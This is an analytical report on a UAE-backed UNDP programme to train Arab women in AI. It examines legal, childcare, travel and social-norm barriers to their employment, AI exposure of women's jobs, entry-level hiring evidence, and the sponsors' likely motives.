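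For decades, governments in the region were the main employers of educated women. A job in a school or ministry offered short hours, maternity leave and security, and most families thought it respectable. Many governments have since slowed hiring, and private firms have not created enough comparable jobs. A graduate may reasonably prefer to wait for a public post than to take a private job with long hours and no contract. UNDP estimates that 90 per cent of the region's young workers are in the informal sector, so private jobs usually offer them little protection.

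This preference still matters in Saudi Arabia, even though private employers there have hired many women. *Female Labor Force Participation in the Middle East and North Africa Region* (Gomez Tamayo, Alrayess and colleagues, 2026) lists it among the remaining limits on women's work, along with gaps in childcare and difficulties with travel.

Private employers can also face extra costs when they hire women. Saudi law used to require separate sections for men and women in shared workplaces, so a firm that hired its first woman might have to rebuild part of its office. Peck calls these "integration costs" in *What Enables Firms to Hire Women?*. Private employment among Saudi women still rose from 71,000 in mid-2011 to 592,000 at the end of 2018. Much of that increase came before the best-known reforms, when the government was already setting quotas for hiring Saudi citizens.

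### Which laws hold women back?

The World Bank's *Women, Business and the Law 2026* scores 190 economies on ten topics, including pay, childcare and entrepreneurship. It scores each economy separately on its laws, the policies and services that support those laws, and how well experts think the authorities enforce them. The regional averages below come from the World Bank's summary for the Middle East and North Africa, and the world averages from its *Women’s Economic Opportunity Laws Only Half Enforced Globally* (2026).

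| | Middle East and North Africa | World |
|---|---|---|
| Laws | 43.2 | 67 |
| Enforcement, in experts' opinion | 37.3 | 53 |
| Supporting policies and services | 36.2 | 47 |

The region includes Malta, whose laws score above the world average, so the Arab average is probably slightly lower.

Laws on pay are among the region's highest-scoring, averaging 64.7, while laws on marriage score 27.5 and laws on safety 22.8. Family law can affect employment as much as labour law does. In some countries, a wife needs her husband's permission to leave the marital home, so her right to equal pay is of little use if he refuses.

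Customs can also persist after a law changes. *Misperceived Social Norms* (Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2020) notes that in 2011 Saudi Arabia stopped requiring a woman to have a male guardian's permission to work, but many employers kept asking for it.

Egypt has made the most progress recently. EnterpriseAM's *World Bank ranks Egypt most improved in women's legal rights* (2026) reports that Egypt's score for laws rose by nearly 10 points in two years, to 48.5. A labour law introduced in April 2025 lifted bans on women working at night and in certain jobs labelled hazardous, and required equal pay for work of equal value. Some restrictions remain, including in the energy sector. Few AI jobs were ever on lists of hazardous work, so AI graduates will probably gain more from the law's provision that lets employees request flexible hours and a different place of work. Jordan has introduced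 a similar rule.

Longer maternity leave could raise or lower women's employment. Egypt extended paid leave for mothers from 90 to 120 days and gave fathers one day. A mother is more likely to return to a job that her employer has kept open, but a firm that pays part of the cost of leave may hesitate to hire young women.

Credit laws matter mainly to founders. If the law lets a bank refuse a woman a loan or require her husband's signature, a seed grant could be the only outside money she can get. Saudi Arabia banned lenders from discriminating by sex as part of its reforms in the late 2010s.

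### Childcare and the journey to work

Women in the region spend five to six times as much time as men on unpaid care, according to UNDP. Governments do little to reduce this work. The region averages only 19.4 out of 100 for policies and services that support childcare, and experts rate enforcement of childcare laws at 23.9. A free AI course would not improve childcare support or enforcement, and a mother would have to find time for the course before she could consider a job.

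Travel is easier to study than childcare because Saudi Arabia changed the rules abruptly. It lifted its ban on women driving in June 2018, but getting a licence took time. Riyadh at first had one driving school for women, with a waiting list of several months. The 30-hour course cost 3,000 riyals ($800), half the average woman's monthly salary and six times what men paid.

This shortage made a randomised trial possible. For *Drivers of Change*, Abou Daher, Field and colleagues (2025) worked with Alnahda Society, a Riyadh charity, and recruited 606 women who were interested in driving. Most were poor. The researchers chose 375 of them at random for immediate free lessons, with test fees and transport to the school covered, and compared them with the other 231. They interviewed 83 per cent of the women by phone one and a half to two and a half years later.

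| Result at follow-up | Without free lessons | Effect of free lessons |
|---|---|---|
| Had a driving licence | 10% | +43 points |
| Had a job | 21% | +9 points |
| Unemployed and looking for work | 57% | −11 points |
| Could make a $265 purchase without family permission | 48% | −9 points |

The offer of driving lessons made women 41 per cent more likely to have a job, a large effect for training that taught no workplace skill. That is roughly one extra job for every five extra licences. At $800 a place, each extra job cost about $9,300, not counting transport and other expenses. The estimate is imprecise because the trial was small. When the researchers reweighted the sample to better represent Saudi women, the gain rose to between 15 and 17 percentage points.

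The average combines two very different results. Among women with no husband and no former husband with whom they shared children, employment rose from 19 to 40 per cent. Women who were married, or divorced with children, were no more likely to work. They had less freedom to spend money than similar women without free lessons, and some appeared to have stopped looking for a job. Abou Daher and colleagues think that husbands and former husbands reacted against women's new independence. Some of the women may have preferred to spend their time on their families, but that would not explain why they had less control over money.

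The obstacles that keep women out of work also kept some out of training. About a fifth of the women offered free driving lessons never started them, although all had said they were interested. Some could not get away from their families at the fixed times, some could not get a male relative's permission, and some doubted that they could learn to drive. An AI course with live sessions would probably lose women for similar reasons.

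Many women also have reason to fear harassment at work or on the way there. Experts rate enforcement of women's right to safety across the region at 14 out of 100, the lowest enforcement score that the World Bank highlights. Lebanon and Egypt have laws against sexual harassment in public places as well as at work, but these laws don't make women feel safer on their commute if the police rarely enforce them.

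### Do Saudi men object as much as people think?

Family approval seems to depend partly on a mistaken belief. In October 2017, Bursztyn and colleagues invited 500 married men aged 18 to 35, all with at least some college education, to a hotel in Riyadh. The men came in groups of about 30 from the same neighbourhood, and each knew about half of his group. They answered an anonymous survey on their phones.

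Of the men surveyed, 87 per cent agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. The men also guessed how many others in the room would agree, with a $20 gift card for the best guess. Their average guess was 63 per cent, and nearly three-quarters guessed too low. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance, in which most people privately hold a view but believe that most others reject it.

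The researchers then showed the true result to half the men, chosen at random. Each man then chose between a $5 gift card and signing his wife up for a service that matches women with jobs. Of the men who had seen the result, 32 per cent chose the service, compared with 23 per cent of those who had not. The increase came from men who had underestimated the others' support.

Three to five months later, the team reached 381 of the men again. Among the wives of informed men, 16 per cent had applied for a job outside the home since the experiment and 6 per cent had been to an interview, compared with 6 per cent and 1 per cent of the other wives. Employment outside the home was 9.4 per cent in the first group and 7.4 per cent in the second, a difference that could be due to chance. The information led more women to look for work, but the trial was too small and too short to establish whether more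 of them found it.

A second experiment gave the information to women. A survey company offered about 300 women a day's work, either phoning people from home or interviewing them in shopping malls for 20 per cent more pay, with transport covered. Only 18 per cent of the women chose the malls. Among women who first heard that 82 per cent of young married men in a national survey supported women working outside the home, 33 per cent did.

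It is unclear how far these results apply to mothers. A man could agree that women should be "allowed" to work while expecting his own wife to stay at home with the children. *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers* repeated the questions with students at King Saud University and again found that people underestimated support, but the pattern was markedly different for questions about how a woman's work affects her family. In the driving trial, more than half the women thought most men they knew would object to mothers working. At the follow-up, women who had been offered free lessons rated the men around them as less supportive than the other women did, perhaps because they had seen how those men reacted.

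### Why did so many more Saudi women start to work?

In 2018, 19.7 per cent of adult Saudi women were in the labour force, according to Brookings' *The spectacular surge of the Saudi female labor force*. By June 2026 the rate was over 34 per cent, according to Arab News' *Inside Saudi Arabia's female economic revolution* (2026). The two sources probably use different measures, since Arab News gives a rate of about 23 per cent for 2016, higher than Brookings' figure for 2018. The government has already beaten the target it set in 2016, which was 30 per cent by 2030. Most of the rise came before 2023, and the rate seems to have levelled off in the mid-30s since then.

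The Saudi government made many changes at about the same time. It let women drive, travel and hold a passport without a guardian's permission, outlawed harassment at work and banned unequal pay. According to Brookings' *Why are Saudi women suddenly starting to take jobs?*, the reforms raised the country's score in the World Bank's legal index by almost 50 points. The government also subsidised wages, commuting and childcare.

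Kaddah (2025), in *Women at Work*, tries to separate these causes by comparing groups of workers between 2016 and 2022. Saudi men's employment barely grew for most of those years and many foreign workers left, so a general boom cannot explain why women did so well. Kaddah gives most of the credit to three changes:

- Legal reforms and changing attitudes opened more firms and industries to women.
- Wage subsidies brought new workers into jobs, especially in 2020.
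- In 2021 the effective minimum wage for Saudi citizens rose from 3,000 to 4,000 riyals a month (about $800 to $1,070), which made work more attractive to women without degrees.

Women gained about 425,000 private-sector jobs in the period, more than 70 per cent of them in 2021 and 2022, when oil revenue and government spending were rising. Kaddah's method can rule out explanations that do not fit the timing, but without a comparison group it cannot measure how many jobs each reform created.

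Saudi Arabia's decision to let women drive is the only reform with evidence from a trial, which tested driving lessons. By 2020, only 2 per cent of Saudi women had a licence. Abou Daher and colleagues calculate that licences account for only about 12 per cent of the national rise in women's employment after the reform, and at most 23 per cent. Ending the ban may have had a wider effect by signalling to employers and families that the government approved of women working, but the trial could not measure this.

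Employment grew fastest among the least educated women, which complicates the argument about skills. Between 2017 and 2021, it rose about sixfold among women who had not finished high school and about fivefold among those who had finished but gone no further. Women with degrees gained much less. In 2022, 25 per cent of those in the labour force were unemployed, compared with 10 per cent of the least educated women. Many had studied education, health or the arts, fields that depend on government spending. More women did begin to choose degrees in business, technology and engineering, and Kaddah thinks this kept graduates from falling further behind. This gives some support to teaching AI, as long as employers are hiring.

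Conditions have improved since then. Zawya's *Saudi unemployment falls to 6.4% as women's jobless rate drops to 9%* covers the first quarter of 2026, and women's lower rate suggests that graduates are also finding work more easily. But about 60 per cent of employed Saudi women earned close to the minimum wage in 2022. The gap between men's and women's pay had widened from 12 to 23 per cent since 2016, partly because so many of the women were new to work.

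Jordan's score for laws rose from 40.6 in 2020 to 59.4 in 2024, according to MENA Startup Digest's *Jordan Ranked Among Top Global Reformers for Women’s Economic Rights*, but women's participation there has stayed at around 14 per cent for two decades. Laws can take years to have an effect, and two countries are too few to support a firm conclusion. But Saudi Arabia also paid firms to hire women while it changed its laws, and Jordan has far less money to do that. Better laws alone seem unlikely to produce a rise like Saudi Arabia's in Egypt or Tunisia.

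### Could women work from home instead?

AI work is easier to do remotely than most work. A woman who labels data or builds software at home needs no driving licence and no separate office, and her husband may object less. She can also apply to firms in other cities or countries, which matters if local firms are not hiring.

Many Saudi women were already working from home before the pandemic. Of the Riyadh men whom Bursztyn and colleagues reached again, 61 per cent said their wives had been working at the time of the experiment, but only 8 per cent said their wives had worked outside the home. In the national survey, the figures were 43 and 4 per cent. Official statistics for 2017 show under 15 per cent of Saudi women in employment. They may have left out a lot of work done at home, or the husbands may have counted occasional jobs. Few men described the work, but most of those who did mentioned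 data entry or customer service by phone.

Most of the women offered a day's interviewing turned down better pay and free transport, which also shows how strong the demand for home-based work can be. But they were hardly typical, because all of them had already expressed interest in phoning from home. Many more chose the malls when they learned that most men approved, so for some women, working from home was a way to avoid disapproval that they had overestimated. Home-based work may prolong this misperception, because neighbours do not see women who work at home.

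Remote work also does not reduce the hours women spend on care. A mother can fit short labelling tasks around a toddler's naps, but she would struggle to debug a program or join a client's call without someone to mind the child. She also needs reliable power and a way to receive money from abroad, which is difficult in Sudan and Yemen. She competes with applicants from much further away, many of whom have more experience.

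Home-based jobs are therefore most promising for women who have the skills but cannot easily travel, including the married women for whom driving lessons did not lead to work. The initiative could help them by finding employers who will hire remotely and teaching graduates how to handle contracts and payment. Women who can travel may do better in an office, where the pay may be higher and junior staff can learn from colleagues.

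### What could the policy track change?

In principle, the initiative's policy track addresses obstacles that courses cannot remove. Barnett writes in *Shut Out of Good Jobs* that governments across the region are trying to get more women to work. They have an economic reason to do so, since the World Bank's *MENAAP* estimates that closing the employment gap could raise income per person by about 50 per cent in the long run in a typical economy in the region. That estimate assumes a far larger change than the initiative could bring about.

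Data reports can lead to reform when someone with influence uses them. In Jordan, the World Bank drew on its legal index in a series of operations that financed the government as it carried out agreed reforms. Jordan then banned sex discrimination and sexual harassment at work and opened industrial jobs to women. UNDP has much less money, so its yearly reports would have more influence if lenders such as the World Bank, which UNDP already lists as a partner, used them this way.

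A report could also change behaviour directly. The Riyadh experiment cost little and worked by telling men what their neighbours thought. The partners could ask the same questions in all 20 countries and publicise the answers wherever people underestimate support for working women. Publicising them would be a poor idea where support turned out to be low.

Model policy frameworks are harder to judge. UNDP already has one, the Digital Policy Framework for the Arab States, which it launched in Doha in November 2025 with Qatar's communications ministry and Ooredoo. The framework is a guide for governments and has three parts, one on networks, one on data and public digital systems such as digital identity, and one on using AI in fields such as health and farming. None is specifically about women or employment.

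A year later, it is unclear how much governments have used the framework. UNDP names no country that has adopted it. For the forum in Doha in September 2026, UNDP planned to propose a "Regional Digital Policy Facility" that would assess countries' policies, help governments plan new rules, and train senior officials. This is a sensible next step because a ministry with few specialists needs help with drafting more than it needs another document. The proposal also suggests that the framework had not yet led to much by itself.

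Governments sometimes adopt model rules, especially technical ones that help business. More than 80 countries, including Jordan, Saudi Arabia and the UAE, have based laws on the UN's 1996 model law on electronic commerce. Governments have been more reluctant to accept rules about women and the family. Most Arab states have joined the UN convention on discrimination against women, but many did so with reservations about the articles on marriage and family life. They would therefore be more likely to adopt a model clause on remote-work contracts than one on guardianship.

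National AI strategies are another obvious place to seek change. Saudi Arabia's 2020 strategy aims for about 20,000 data and AI specialists by 2030, and Egypt's second strategy aims for 30,000. Neither headline target includes a share for women, though the governments may have set one in more detailed plans. The first data report could list which of the 20 countries have such a goal. A target would not create jobs by itself, but Saudi Arabia's goal for women's participation came with subsidies and legal changes. It also gave officials a way to see whether they were meeting it.

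National dialogues will achieve little if only digital ministries attend. A minister for AI can set rules for publicly funded courses and hire women for government AI projects, but has no power over nurseries, bus routes or family law. The partners would need the ministries of labour, transport, justice and finance to take part, and somebody would have to offer money. A pilot that paid for childcare for randomly chosen graduates of the AI course would give those ministries better evidence than a general discussion of barriers.

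## Will AI leave jobs for the women it trains?

Even a woman with a nursery place, a driving licence and a supportive family may find that the job she trained for has changed. AI systems already do much of the data entry, bookkeeping and routine programming that firms used to give to junior staff. A short AI course could easily lead a beginner towards one of those fields.

### What does "exposure" to AI measure?

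Economists estimate how much AI could affect an occupation by scoring its exposure. They list the tasks that people in the job do, judge how far AI could do or speed up each one, and combine the results. The most widely used scores come from a 2023 study led by OpenAI, which counted a task as exposed if a language model would at least halve the time it took without making the result worse (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, *AI Exposure Scores*, 2026).

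The ILO and NASK, a Polish research institute, published a more international index in 2025. It starts from nearly 30,000 tasks in Poland's official list of occupations. Some 1,640 workers judged a sample of the tasks, experts reviewed their answers, and a model trained on the results scored the rest. The index takes account of both the average score of an occupation's tasks and how much the scores vary, according to Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler (2026), in *Disruption without Dividend?*

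In an invented example, a payroll clerk has five tasks that score 0.8, 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.6. The average is 0.7, and AI could help with all of them. A teacher scores 0.9 for planning lessons and 0.7 for writing tests, but only 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 for running group work, keeping order and meeting parents. Her average is 0.4, and her scores vary widely. On scores like these, the clerk's job is a candidate for automation, while AI could change the teacher's job but hardly take it over.

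A high score means AI could do the tasks, but employers may not use it or dismiss anyone. The ILO's *One in four jobs at risk of being transformed by GenAI* stresses that its figures show potential exposure and that most exposed jobs are more likely to change than disappear. Demand can also grow when work gets cheaper. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) gives the example of bank tellers. Cash machines took over deposits, but banks then opened more branches and hired tellers to sell other products.

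The scores are also less reliable than they look. Lund and colleagues cite a test in which three recent AI models applied the 2023 rules to the same jobs, and their average exposure scores differed by a factor of 3.6. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026) traces its largest disagreement with the 2023 scores to tasks that AI could do only with software nobody has built yet. How much those tasks should count is a choice that data cannot settle. An index is therefore safer for ranking jobs than for predicting how many will disappear.

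### Why are women's jobs more exposed?

Women's jobs are more exposed to AI than men's in most countries studied. *The Jagged Global Economy* (Murugan, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) found this in 126 of 138 countries, and an ILO brief published in March 2026 found it in 88 per cent of the countries it covered.

The table's worldwide figures come from UN News' *AI threatens one in four jobs* (2025), its figures for rich countries from the ILO's announcement of the index, and its Arab figures from the ILO's *Navigating the digital and artificial intelligence revolution in Arab labour markets* (2025).

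| Share of jobs | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| World, highest exposure | 4.7% | 2.4% |
| High-income countries, highest exposure | 9.6% | 3.5% |
| 12 Arab countries, high risk of automation | 5.3% | 1.6% |
| 12 Arab countries, high risk, young workers only | 5.9% | 1.2% |
| 12 Arab countries, AI likely to assist the worker | 22.7% | 13.0% |

The Arab figures use an older ILO method from 2023, so they are not directly comparable with the rest. They also leave out Egypt and the rest of North Africa. According to eTrade for all, the 12 countries covered are those of the Gulf and the Levant, plus Iraq and Yemen.

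Clerical work accounts for most of the gap. Many secretaries, bookkeeping clerks and bank tellers are women, and their tasks follow set rules and are already done on a computer. Men more often work in construction, factories and manual trades, where a language model is of little use. In the ILO's March 2026 brief, 16 per cent of female-dominated occupations fell into the highest exposure categories, compared with 3 per cent of male-dominated ones.

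A modest number of jobs in the 12 Arab countries are at high risk of automation, about half a million held by women and 0.7 million held by men. Women hold roughly one job in six in these countries but about 40 per cent of the jobs at high risk. Another 2 million women, including many teachers and nurses, have jobs in which AI would probably help them. According to the ILO, this share of women's employment is larger than in any other region.

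### What if most women have no job to lose?

Only about one in five Arab women of working age is in the labour force. If 5.3 per cent of those in the labour force had a job at high risk, that would be about one in every hundred working-age women. Most women in the region are outside the labour force, so the bigger danger for them is that AI removes jobs they might have taken later.

Gmyrek and colleagues argue that office jobs are a large part of the good jobs in poorer countries generally, and that clerical work was one of the main ways women entered employment in today's rich countries. If firms in Amman or Tunis automate their back offices before they have hired many women, fewer women there may be able to enter employment this way. Layoff figures would not show the damage, because nobody would lose her job.

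They also found that the harm could come before the benefits. People in jobs that AI could automate usually have internet access already, even in low-income countries, so an employer can automate their work fairly quickly. Many of the people AI could help have poor connections or none. But standard indices probably overstate the effect of AI in poorer countries, because they are based on the assumption that people with the same job title do the same work everywhere. Workers in developing countries do much less of the analysis that generative AI is good at.

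Many of the women who have jobs work for the state. About half of employed women across Egypt, Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon, Palestine and Syria are in education, health or public administration, according to UN Women's *Women's Employment at Risk in the Arab States* (2026). Governments can be slow to replace staff with software, though they can stop hiring without announcing it. In farming areas, women's exposure may be lower than men's, as Murugan and colleagues found in India and Pakistan. They have no estimate for Saudi Arabia and none by sex for Egypt, so the comparison omits two of the largest economies among the 20 countries.

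AI can also affect a woman with no job through her relatives' wages. Murugan and colleagues looked at 19 countries where money sent home by workers abroad exceeds a tenth of national income. In 18 of them, exposure to AI rose when the researchers accounted for where those workers live. A family in Lebanon or Yemen that depends on a son's office job in the Gulf is similarly exposed.

The ILO has tried to model the overall effect on employment in the 12 countries. With near-universal broadband, they would have about 186,000 more jobs in 2035 than otherwise. With both broadband and AI, the gain falls to 118,000, so in this model AI itself slightly reduces employment. The AI scenario starts with losses and begins to recover in 2028, so many of the initiative's graduates would enter the job market near the low point. These numbers are small for a workforce of about 54 million, and the ILO warns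 against treating them as a forecast.

### Has AI reduced entry-level hiring?

Most of the detailed evidence comes from the United States. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses monthly payroll records for 3.5 to 5 million American workers. The study first appeared in August 2025 and now extends to June 2026.

They found that between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 per cent in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 per cent in the rest. Employment of this age group in the exposed occupations is therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the rest. A year earlier the shortfall was 15 per cent. Employment of 35- to 49-year-olds in the exposed occupations grew by about 10 per cent.

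Employment of young people fell mostly because firms hired fewer of them; departures did not rise. The falls were concentrated in jobs where people mainly use AI to do tasks for them. Employment held steady or grew in jobs where people use AI to help them do the work themselves. The total number of jobs at these firms rose.

Critics doubt that AI is the cause. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) argues that the decline began before ChatGPT's release and that interest rates explain what followed. When its statistical model includes interest rates, exposure to AI does not help explain unemployment after the release. But the paper studies unemployment across broad groups of occupations, which may hide a drop in hiring among people in their early twenties.

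Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested the same idea on their own data. The gap between the fifths of occupations most and least exposed to AI barely changed, at 18 percentage points, when they allowed for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates. Allowing for education halved it to 9 points. This second result is harder to interpret, because a weak market for graduates could be a separate problem or could be how AI affects hiring. The gap is also smaller in national surveys than in the payroll data. They call their results descriptive and do not claim to have shown that AI caused them.

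AI has probably reduced entry-level hiring in some American occupations, but by less than 19 per cent. The gap has kept growing long after interest rates peaked, which is hard to explain without AI, but part of it clearly has other causes.

*Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?* (2026) found a different pattern in several other countries, where employment grew faster in more exposed occupations both before and after generative AI spread. However, the least exposed occupations improved most between the two periods, and the study's test for job losses linked to AI was inconclusive. The study compares nine very broad groups of occupations, so it could easily miss a fall in employment among new graduates.

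Comparable hiring figures for the Gulf, Egypt and Jordan are hard to find, and the closest evidence is about employers' use of AI. In a 2024 survey of 140 senior executives in the Gulf, 73 per cent said their organisations had tried generative AI but only 11 per cent had gained measurable value from it, according to *Artificial intelligence and the Gulf Cooperation Council workforce* (2025). Firms at that stage are unlikely to have cut many junior posts because of AI, though the survey is two years old and the field changes quickly. New data would also be hard to interpret, because the effects of AI would be mixed with those of the 2026 Middle East crisis, which has put up to 3.6 million jobs in the region at risk, according to estimates cited by UN Women.

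The American results may appear later or be weaker in Cairo, where junior employees cost far less and firms therefore save less by replacing them. Those lower local wages do not protect a woman who freelances online for American clients.

### The data labeller

Data labelling seems a good first job for many of the women the initiative wants to reach, because it takes only weeks to learn and suits women who work from home. But the simplest labelling is also easy to automate. Current models can sort complaints by topic or mark the cars in a photograph, and a company can then pay people to check only the doubtful cases.

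The remaining work requires more knowledge. A nurse can judge whether a chatbot's medical advice is safe, and a woman from Sfax can tell whether a sentence sounds like real Tunisian Arabic. Models still write some Arabic dialects badly, which gives Arabic speakers an advantage they lack in English. Meem Foundation's *Ureed AI-Forward Flagship Program* was sensible in this respect because it taught women to prepare data for "Arabic-first" applications. The foundation approved the program's grant in 2023 but does not report how many of the women found paid work.

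Nobody seems to publish good figures on demand for labellers in the region, and exposure indices are little help. Lund and colleagues point out that most of these indices rely on an American list of occupations that has no category for data workers, many of whom live in poorer countries. Training thousands of women in basic labelling would be a considerable risk for the partners unless a buyer had promised work.

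### The junior programmer

Coding agents can now take a written request, change a program, run the tests and correct their own mistakes. They often finish tasks that would take an experienced programmer a day or more. They do best on small, clearly described tasks, the kind that companies used to give beginners to learn from.

Demand for beginners has weakened, at least in the United States, according to Brynjolfsson and colleagues, whose case studies include software development. Gmyrek and colleagues cite a study that found that online freelance job postings for tasks such as writing and coding fell by 21 per cent, relative to those for manual work, after ChatGPT appeared. This makes freelancing for foreign clients a less reliable plan for a new graduate in Irbid than it was in 2021.

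The successful coding courses in Latin America and Poland took place before these agents existed. Their results are still the best evidence on such courses, but a programme that copied the courses today would probably produce smaller gains.

Experienced specialists seem better placed, and Gulf executives named a lack of talent as one of the main reasons their AI projects had produced so little value. Saudi Arabia had trained 779,000 citizens in data and AI by May 2025, but only 9,775 of them, about 1.3 per cent, were specialists. So there can be too few skilled people and too many beginners at the same time. Cheaper programming may also lead small firms to order software they could not afford before, and a woman who understands a clinic or a warehouse could build it for them with an AI agent's help. She would need to know what to ask for and how to tell whether the program works.

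### The accountant and the teacher

Both women would use AI in their current professions, but their prospects differ. The ILO lists accounting and bookkeeping clerks among the jobs that AI could automate, and schoolteachers among those it would assist.

AI can read an invoice, suggest which account it belongs to, match it with a payment and draft a reminder to the customer. Someone still has to notice that a supplier has billed twice and answer to the tax office for the accounts, so an accountant with ten years' experience can use AI to take on more clients. Her firm may then need fewer trainees to enter invoices, and a graduate who has learned the same tools would compete for the remaining jobs.

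A teacher can ask AI for a lesson plan, three versions of a worksheet or a first attempt at marking, but she still has to manage 40 children. Demand for teachers depends mainly on the number of pupils and the government's budget. A course could save an employed teacher several hours a week and perhaps improve her lessons, but it will not create a post for a woman who has been waiting years for one. Given how many Arab women work in schools, hospitals and ministries, the employed teacher may be the most typical user the initiative could train. Her gains would barely show in an employment survey, so the partners would have to measure the time she saves or how much her pupils learn.

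### How soon would the lessons be out of date?

There seems to be no direct research on how quickly AI courses go out of date, but the technology's progress gives some idea. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that AI's score on a test of software engineering rose from 4.4 to 71.7 per cent between 2023 and 2024. A programming course written in late 2023 would have taught women to copy short pieces of code from a chatbot and fix them by hand. By late 2026, an AI agent could do most of that unaided. The new initiative is also due to last three years, so a course written at the start and never revised would be about that old by the end.

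Parts of a course age at different speeds. The following are estimates, based on how the tools have changed since 2023:

| Trainee | Likely to date within about a year | Likely to last three years |
|---|---|---|
| Data labeller | Using a particular labelling tool; simple sorting and tagging | Judging dialect, facts and safety; writing clear guidelines |
| Junior programmer | Using a particular coding agent; writing routine code by hand | Breaking down a problem, testing, security, how databases work |
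| Accountant | Prompts for particular software; typing in invoices | Accounting rules, checking for errors, protecting clients' data |
| Teacher | Menus and prompt templates | Judging materials, designing tests, knowing when pupils should work without AI |

Much of the material that stays useful is ordinary professional knowledge, which takes longer to teach than the use of a tool. The partners could update the rest every six months and let earlier graduates return for the new lessons. "Arabic-first" teaching would make these updates more expensive, because each would need new Arabic text and perhaps video. The unpublished budget would have to cover that work until 2029.

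### Does high exposure make training more urgent?

The ILO thinks AI will leave jobs for women who are trained to use it. It recommends better access to digital training, especially for women and clerical workers, because an employee who cannot use the new tools will have trouble keeping a job that changes around her. Women also use AI at work less than men do. *From Exposure to Adoption* found this gap even between European men and women in the same occupation, so women's choice of jobs does not fully explain it. Murugan and colleagues warn that women could be harmed in two ways, if their jobs are more exposed to AI and the men who adopt it first take over some of their work.

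The opposite view is that a short course will mostly teach things AI can already do. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI is better at replacing knowledge from textbooks and written procedures than knowledge gained through practice. If they are right, the young American workers fared worse because they knew little beyond what they had studied. A few weeks of online lessons would give a beginner in Algiers the same kind of knowledge.

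The two positions apply to different women. A bookkeeper who already knows her firm's customers and habits can combine that experience with AI, so there is a good case for training her soon. The 99,000 places would be enough for about a fifth of the women in high-risk jobs in the 12 countries the ILO studied, so the partners could reasonably give secretaries and bookkeeping clerks priority in the middle tier.

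For a graduate with no work experience, jobs' exposure to AI is a reason to choose the training subject carefully and to teach it through real work. She might test an AI tool for a local clinic, with a professional checking her results, and finish with work she could show an employer. That would cost far more than a set of videos. Experience alone may also not be enough, as the wage vouchers in Jordan showed.

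## Why is the UAE sponsoring this, and what are the objections?

In the same week as the forum in Dubai, the UAE and the Dominican government pledged to teach one million Dominicans, about one in eleven, to use AI and write prompts for it, Al Bayan reported. That is ten times as many people as the initiative for Arab women aims to train. The UAE has made several such pledges since late 2025, and comparing them gives some idea of why it offers training to people who are not its citizens.

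| Pledge | Partners | Target | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| "AI for All", October 2025 | AI Office and Google | No number; people of all ages in the UAE | Teach the basics of AI and help small firms use it |
| Digital leadership for African women, July 2026 | General Women's Union | No number | Train women to run digital projects and teach younger women to program |
| SAFE-T, September 2026 | General Women's Union, Ministry of Justice and the UN Office on Drugs and Crime | No number | Reduce online violence against women |
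| "One million AI experts", November 2026 | Government Knowledge Exchange Office and the Dominican government | 1 million | Teach AI and prompt-writing |

The details of the first three come from *AI for All* by Nakache (2025), who runs Google's business in the region; the Abu Dhabi newspaper Aletihad; and Al Bayan's *برعاية الشيخة فاطمة بنت مبارك .. الإمارات تطلق المبادرة العالمية "SAFE-T* (2026). Sheikha Fatima bint Mubarak, the president's mother, chairs the General Women's Union, a state-backed body.

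SAFE-T's first phase consists of a framework for governments, a global centre and digital safety tools, and the programme is not a training course. It is the only one of the four whose launch report named a funder, the Ministry of Justice. The African programme is the most similar to the new initiative. It offers advanced AI courses for women already in work and workshops for beginners. Women from Mauritania and Comoros, whom the Arab initiative leaves out, could presumably apply to the African programme, and women from Egypt or Morocco might qualify for both.

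The AI Office is a partner in only one of the four. Different parts of the government seem to be making similar promises, possibly for different reasons.

### What might the UAE want?

The official reason is development. Al Bayan presented the initiative as a way to increase the Arab region's share in the global digital economy and give people equal access to knowledge. The list of countries gives this some support, because a government seeking only a commercial return would be unlikely to start with Somalia or Yemen, but a published budget would be much better evidence.

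The UAE also needs skilled people. Nearly nine in ten of its residents are foreigners, and in 2021 the government said it would offer long-term visas to 100,000 coders. Graduates of the initiative's top tier would be obvious candidates for such visas. Tunisia or Egypt could lose some of their best engineers to Dubai as a result, although emigrants also send money home. But most of the 99,000 trainees will be users of AI, whom the UAE has little reason to recruit. If UNDP and Women in AI did draw up the plan before the AI Office joined, the UAE is even less likely to have designed it as a source of staff.

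A related motive may be to find customers. Google gains from "AI for All" because people who learn AI with its help may go on using its products. Abu Dhabi has funded language models, including some for Arabic, and using these models in a course would introduce them to thousands of women. The partners have not said which tools they will use, so there is no evidence for this motive yet.

The evidence for diplomacy is better, though it comes from the Dominican pledge. The two governments announced that pledge at a conference with 120 companies, where the themes included strategic investment and logistics, according to World Governments Summit's *WGS Dialogue for Latin America and the Caribbean Explores Stronger Cooperation* (2026). President Luis Abinader thanked the UAE's leaders for investing in a long-term relationship and said he wanted more investment and business between the two regions.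 Other deals at the event covered tourism and school computers. The charity of DP World, the Dubai ports company that runs a large Dominican container port, was a partner in the schools project. Training was therefore one fairly cheap part of a wider relationship. The Arab initiative may serve a similar purpose, but no trade or investment deals seem to have accompanied it.

Reputation is the easiest motive to find in officials' statements. In September 2025 a minister of state, Sheikh Shakhboot bin Nahyan, helped launch a separate programme, for African women, called SHE Powers Africa. Aletihad reported that he called the UAE's experience "an inspiration to women worldwide". He led the UAE's delegation to the Dominican Republic a year later.

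Officials probably hold several of these motives at once. Diplomacy and reputation best explain why the partners announced a round number at a public event before they published a budget or a curriculum. Those two motives don't explain the details of UNDP's plan, such as three tiers of lessons in Arabic and yearly data reports, which seem to come from people who want to run a programme.

### What does UNDP gain?

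UNDP needs money. In recent years, only a little over a tenth of its income has been core funding, which it can spend as it likes. Governments give most of the rest for particular projects or countries. The United States, Germany, Britain and France, which have long been among the largest aid donors, all cut their aid budgets in 2025. A rich government in the region that wants to sponsor digital projects is therefore very welcome, especially to a bureau whose reviewers had already told it to improve its fundraising. The amount the UAE is paying for this initiative, if any, is not public.

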